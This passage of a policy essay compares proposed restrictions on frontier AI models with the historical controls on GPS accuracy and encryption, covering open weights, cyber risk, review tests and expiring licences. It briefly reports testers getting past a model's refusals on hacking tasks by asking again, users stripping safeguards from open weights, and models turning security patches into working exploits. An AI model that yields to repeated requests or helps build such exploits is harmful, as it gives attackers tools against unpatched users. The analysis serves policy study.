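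Jamming also works no matter who broadcasts the signal, but an American company's checks don't affect models that others supply. An open-weight model may have no supplier in a position to check anything. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly ones that involved taking software apart to see how it worked, and the testers simply asked again a few times.

Porteous and Kaplan acknowledge much of this. They note that no single office controls AI as the Pentagon controlled GPS, that more than a dozen developers are not far behind the leaders, and that models improve almost every month. They want Congress to fund stronger safeguards, such as ways to trace misuse to a user or verify what a computer is running.

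Their claim that the GPS error gave the Pentagon time is less convincing, because the error protected little by 1995 and the Pentagon could have developed jamming without it. Their condition that somebody fund a replacement in the meantime is sounder.

### Selling a model, publishing it or keeping it

AI developers have even stronger commercial reasons to open their technology than GPS manufacturers had. The Chicago Policy Review puts private investment in American AI companies at nearly $286 billion in 2025 and argues that their growth depends on customers worldwide. The Pentagon's contracts with four leading developers are worth up to $200 million each, so government work cannot replace that market.

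Some companies also gain by giving models away. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights of Kimi K3 could spread the model far beyond the computers Moonshot owned and help the company compete with American firms that keep their weights private. Moonshot had too few computers and had been forced to turn subscribers away, but once the weights were published, others could run the model on their own machines.

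A developer might still do better by keeping its best model to itself. An AI company can use a model to help build the next one, whereas a satellite company cannot use its pictures to design a better satellite. The AI company can sell access at the same time, but the two can conflict. If computing capacity is scarce, serving customers leaves less for research. If rivals buy access, they can train their own models on its outputs and narrow the lead. Both problems grow as models get better at research, so the commercial pressure for release could be weakest for the most capable models.

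Restrictions can also benefit the companies that officials trust. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, suggests that early government access to a company's models may help the company win contracts and keep competitors out. Some makers of differential GPS equipment likewise profited from the error their products corrected. An AI company on good terms with officials might therefore campaign less hard for open access than the encryption companies did in the 1990s.

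### How much harm one user could do

Someone who misused an accurate GPS signal also needed a weapon to guide, and a criminal who used encryption to hide a crime still had to carry it out. But an AI model can do much of the work of an attack itself. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in Firefox's source code but had not yet sent users the update, so attackers could use the fixes to find flaws that every user still had.

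Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

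Events in autumn 2026 gave both sides some support. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October as the point when AI's hacking risks began to materialise. Emergency response teams were under strain, but Lambert thought this looked like the system working, because more people were finding and fixing flaws. He expected the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off.

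Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what a model finds. A browser maker can update most of its users within weeks, while a hospital or water company may keep the same equipment for years. Biology is a harder case because nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new pathogen. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. This shows that its safeguards are weaker, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone make a weapon. AISI also warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

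Intelligence agencies expected that removing the deliberate error from civilian GPS signals would do little harm. No one can make a similar judgement about frontier AI as a whole, because each new model can do things the last one could not.

### Hosted access and published weights

A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. AISI notes that users can also remove the safeguards, often easily, and run copies where nobody can monitor them. How easily officials could reverse a decision to open access made little difference in the earlier cases, but it matters more for AI because a mistake with published weights could do serious harm before defenders adapted.

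The American review process does not yet reflect this difference. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework covers certain closed models but reportedly no open-source ones. Officials are therefore reviewing models that a company could still withdraw, but not the open-source models that nobody could withdraw.

The ability to recall a model also has a drawback, because customers cannot be sure of keeping access. After foreigners lost access to Anthropic's two models in June, other governments had more reason to build their own, as Europe had done with satellite navigation. RUSI cites a European Commission package on technological independence and a planned "fully sovereign" British model. It expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. An article in the Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington promise close allies protection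 against abrupt withdrawal, in return for common security standards. Such a promise would bring hosted access closer to a lasting opening, but officials would find it harder to use access as leverage in a dispute.

### What the encryption controls suggest

Vermeer considers the encryption controls a cautionary tale. Encryption and AI both have civilian and military uses, and both can be copied. He warns governments against relying on control of software or model weights, and against policies that set national security against the success of their own companies. But he expects the risks from AI to be larger than those from encryption, so he does not conclude that governments should leave AI alone.

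Instead, he sets out three possibilities:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, they could borrow from nuclear controls, which concentrate on materials and machinery.
- If the dangers are small, governments could leave most decisions to private groups that agree on common standards, as they did with the Internet.
- If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, strict controls could fail as the encryption controls did. Governments might do better to seek agreement among researchers, as biologists did in the 1970s when they paused some genetic experiments until they had safety rules.

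A single model can move from the first group to the third. Training it may take a huge number of specialised chips, but once the developer publishes the weights, other people can run and alter it with far fewer. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful before publication, and the encryption comparison afterwards. Vermeer also points out a limit to his alternative. Biologists broadly agreed on the risks of those experiments, but AI researchers do not agree on the risks of AI.

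Cody goes further and argues that controls on AI models must fail because governments cannot "embargo math that's already out". As a more recent failure, he cites the controls on intrusion software that the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added in 2013. The definitions were so vague that they covered legitimate security testing, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. Cody also points out that the order of June 2026 left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 available. In AISI's tests, that model had completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts.

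This is a strong argument against restricting one company's product while its rivals sell something similar, but a weaker one against AI controls in general. Programmers abroad could write strong encryption from published descriptions, but the mathematics behind a frontier model is no use without its weights, which a developer can keep on its own computers. Cody accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, because the machines are bulky and few companies make them. Those machines make the chips that train AI models, so controlling them also affects who can build a model.

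### Judging a model by added risk or by ability

Governments also have to decide what makes a model dangerous enough to restrict. The two theories that Hoefer separates lead to two tests. Under an added-risk test, governments would compare a model with what adversaries can already get. Under an ability-based test, they would assess only the model itself.

The added-risk test follows the same reasoning as the foreign-availability rules and the 2020 licensing tiers for satellite images. It avoids restrictions that burden American companies and deny an adversary nothing. But officials who apply it to one model at a time could approve a long series of small steps. If each new model could go 10% beyond the best one available, eight releases would more than double the ability on offer:

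1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14.

An official could truthfully say of every release that it had added little.

The best argument for an ability-based test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. Hoefer adds that this test is easier to run, because officials can test one model in a laboratory, but to measure added risk they must also know what every other model can do. He expects agencies to drift towards the ability-based test for this reason, whether or not it is better.

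When technology improves quickly, a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products unless officials keep raising it. The 1996 limit on computer exports had this problem, and an ability-based limit on AI would have it too, including for models that anyone could download.

Which of the two tests suits a decision depends on whether the release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a hosted model, so officials can wait for evidence that it adds to the danger. Publishing weights is irreversible, so there is a stronger case for judging the model by what it can do, even if a similar one is about to appear. Hoefer mainly complains that the government has not published any standard linking test results to restrictions. RUSI similarly criticizes the June executive order because its threshold for reviewing a model is classified. Without a public standard, a company cannot tell in advance which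 test officials will use.

### Whether the holders could block a later opening

The holders of a very capable AI model might be able to use it to weaken the pressures that opened GPS and encryption to the public. The Pentagon's better GPS signal did not help it win arguments in Congress. The National Security Agency gained more from restricting strong encryption, since weak encryption made messages easier to read, but it could not stop foreigners from writing stronger ciphers.

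They could use it to speed up their own research, so that other suppliers never caught up. At Epoch's rate of 2 points a month, suppose the holder's progress became half as fast again while everyone else's stayed the same. The gap would grow by 1 point a month:

8 + (1 × 12) = 20 points after a year.

At the old rate, the others would need ten months instead of four to cover that distance. The holder could also use the model to spy on competitors or sabotage their work. A government that could grant or refuse access might come to value the influence this gave it over its allies, and keep the restriction after the original danger had passed.

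The public evidence does not show a lead of this kind. The measured lag was three months in October 2025, four in May 2026 and 93 days in December, although the last figure comes from a different index. Several American companies have frontier models and compete for customers, so one of them could gain by releasing what the others withheld. A lasting block would require one holder to get far ahead, or a government to enforce it on all the companies.

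The American nuclear monopoly is a better precedent than GPS because the bomb gave its holder great power, yet the monopoly lasted only four years. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and describes several reasons why such a lead is hard to keep. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the wartime bomb project, and he expects key AI ideas to leak even under similar security. Another study finds that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors suggest that rivals might threaten to attack the computers of any country that tried to dominate through AI.

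These precedents make a permanent monopoly less likely, but an AI model can help design its successor, which a bomb could not. The risk of a monopoly therefore depends on how much models speed up the development of better ones. Public rankings are a poor guide to this because they leave out models that companies keep to themselves. If the holder of such a model pulled far ahead, outsiders might not find out until it was too late to catch up.

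### Writing a restriction that expires

If holders might be reluctant to give up a restriction, a law could make it end by default. The temporary conditions on new satellite images, for example, lasted a year unless officials could show that they still needed them. A year would be too long for hacking ability, because open-weight models catch up in four to seven months. AISI describes that period as time for defenders to prepare, which suggests that the deadline could be based on it.

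Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January that can find and exploit software flaws beyond the reach of any public model. A licence could set these terms:

1. Only vetted defenders may use the model for the first four months.
2. On 1 May the public gets hosted access, with monitoring, unless the responsible agency shows that defenders need longer.
3. The agency can get two extensions of two months each, the second ending on 1 September. After that, only a cabinet secretary can ask for more time, and must publish the reasons.
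4. If an open-weight model matches the restricted one on the agency's tests, the restriction ends 30 days later.
5. A separate rule covers the weights, and permission to publish them never arrives by default.

Suppose also that the defenders find 10,000 serious flaws at the start and repair 1,500 a month. After *t* months, the number left is

10,000 − 1,500*t*.

On 1 May, 4,000 flaws would remain, which would be a good reason to extend the restriction. On 1 July, 1,000 would remain, and the defenders would finish fixing them later that month. If an open-weight model caught up on 1 June, 2,500 flaws would still be open. The restriction would end at the start of July with about 1,000 still open, but by then attackers could already be using the open-weight model.

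The agency would have to count a flaw as repaired only once most users had installed the update, because publishing a fix can help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed. Someone outside the agency would also need to be able to check the count. No outsider could make a similar check on the satellite conditions that stayed in force past their 2023 deadline.

Automatic expiry would suit biology less well, because there is no list of flaws to work through and reaching a set date would not make people any safer from a new disease. It would be more sensible to restrict biological abilities until the developer could show that its safeguards worked.

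The June executive order could not impose such terms, because its review is voluntary. Congress would probably have to create the licence and decide what happens when restrictions on successive models overlap. Anthropic released new versions in June, September and November 2026. If each had been restricted for four months, each new restriction would have begun before the previous one ended, and the public would have stayed a model behind, as in Leicht's scenario.
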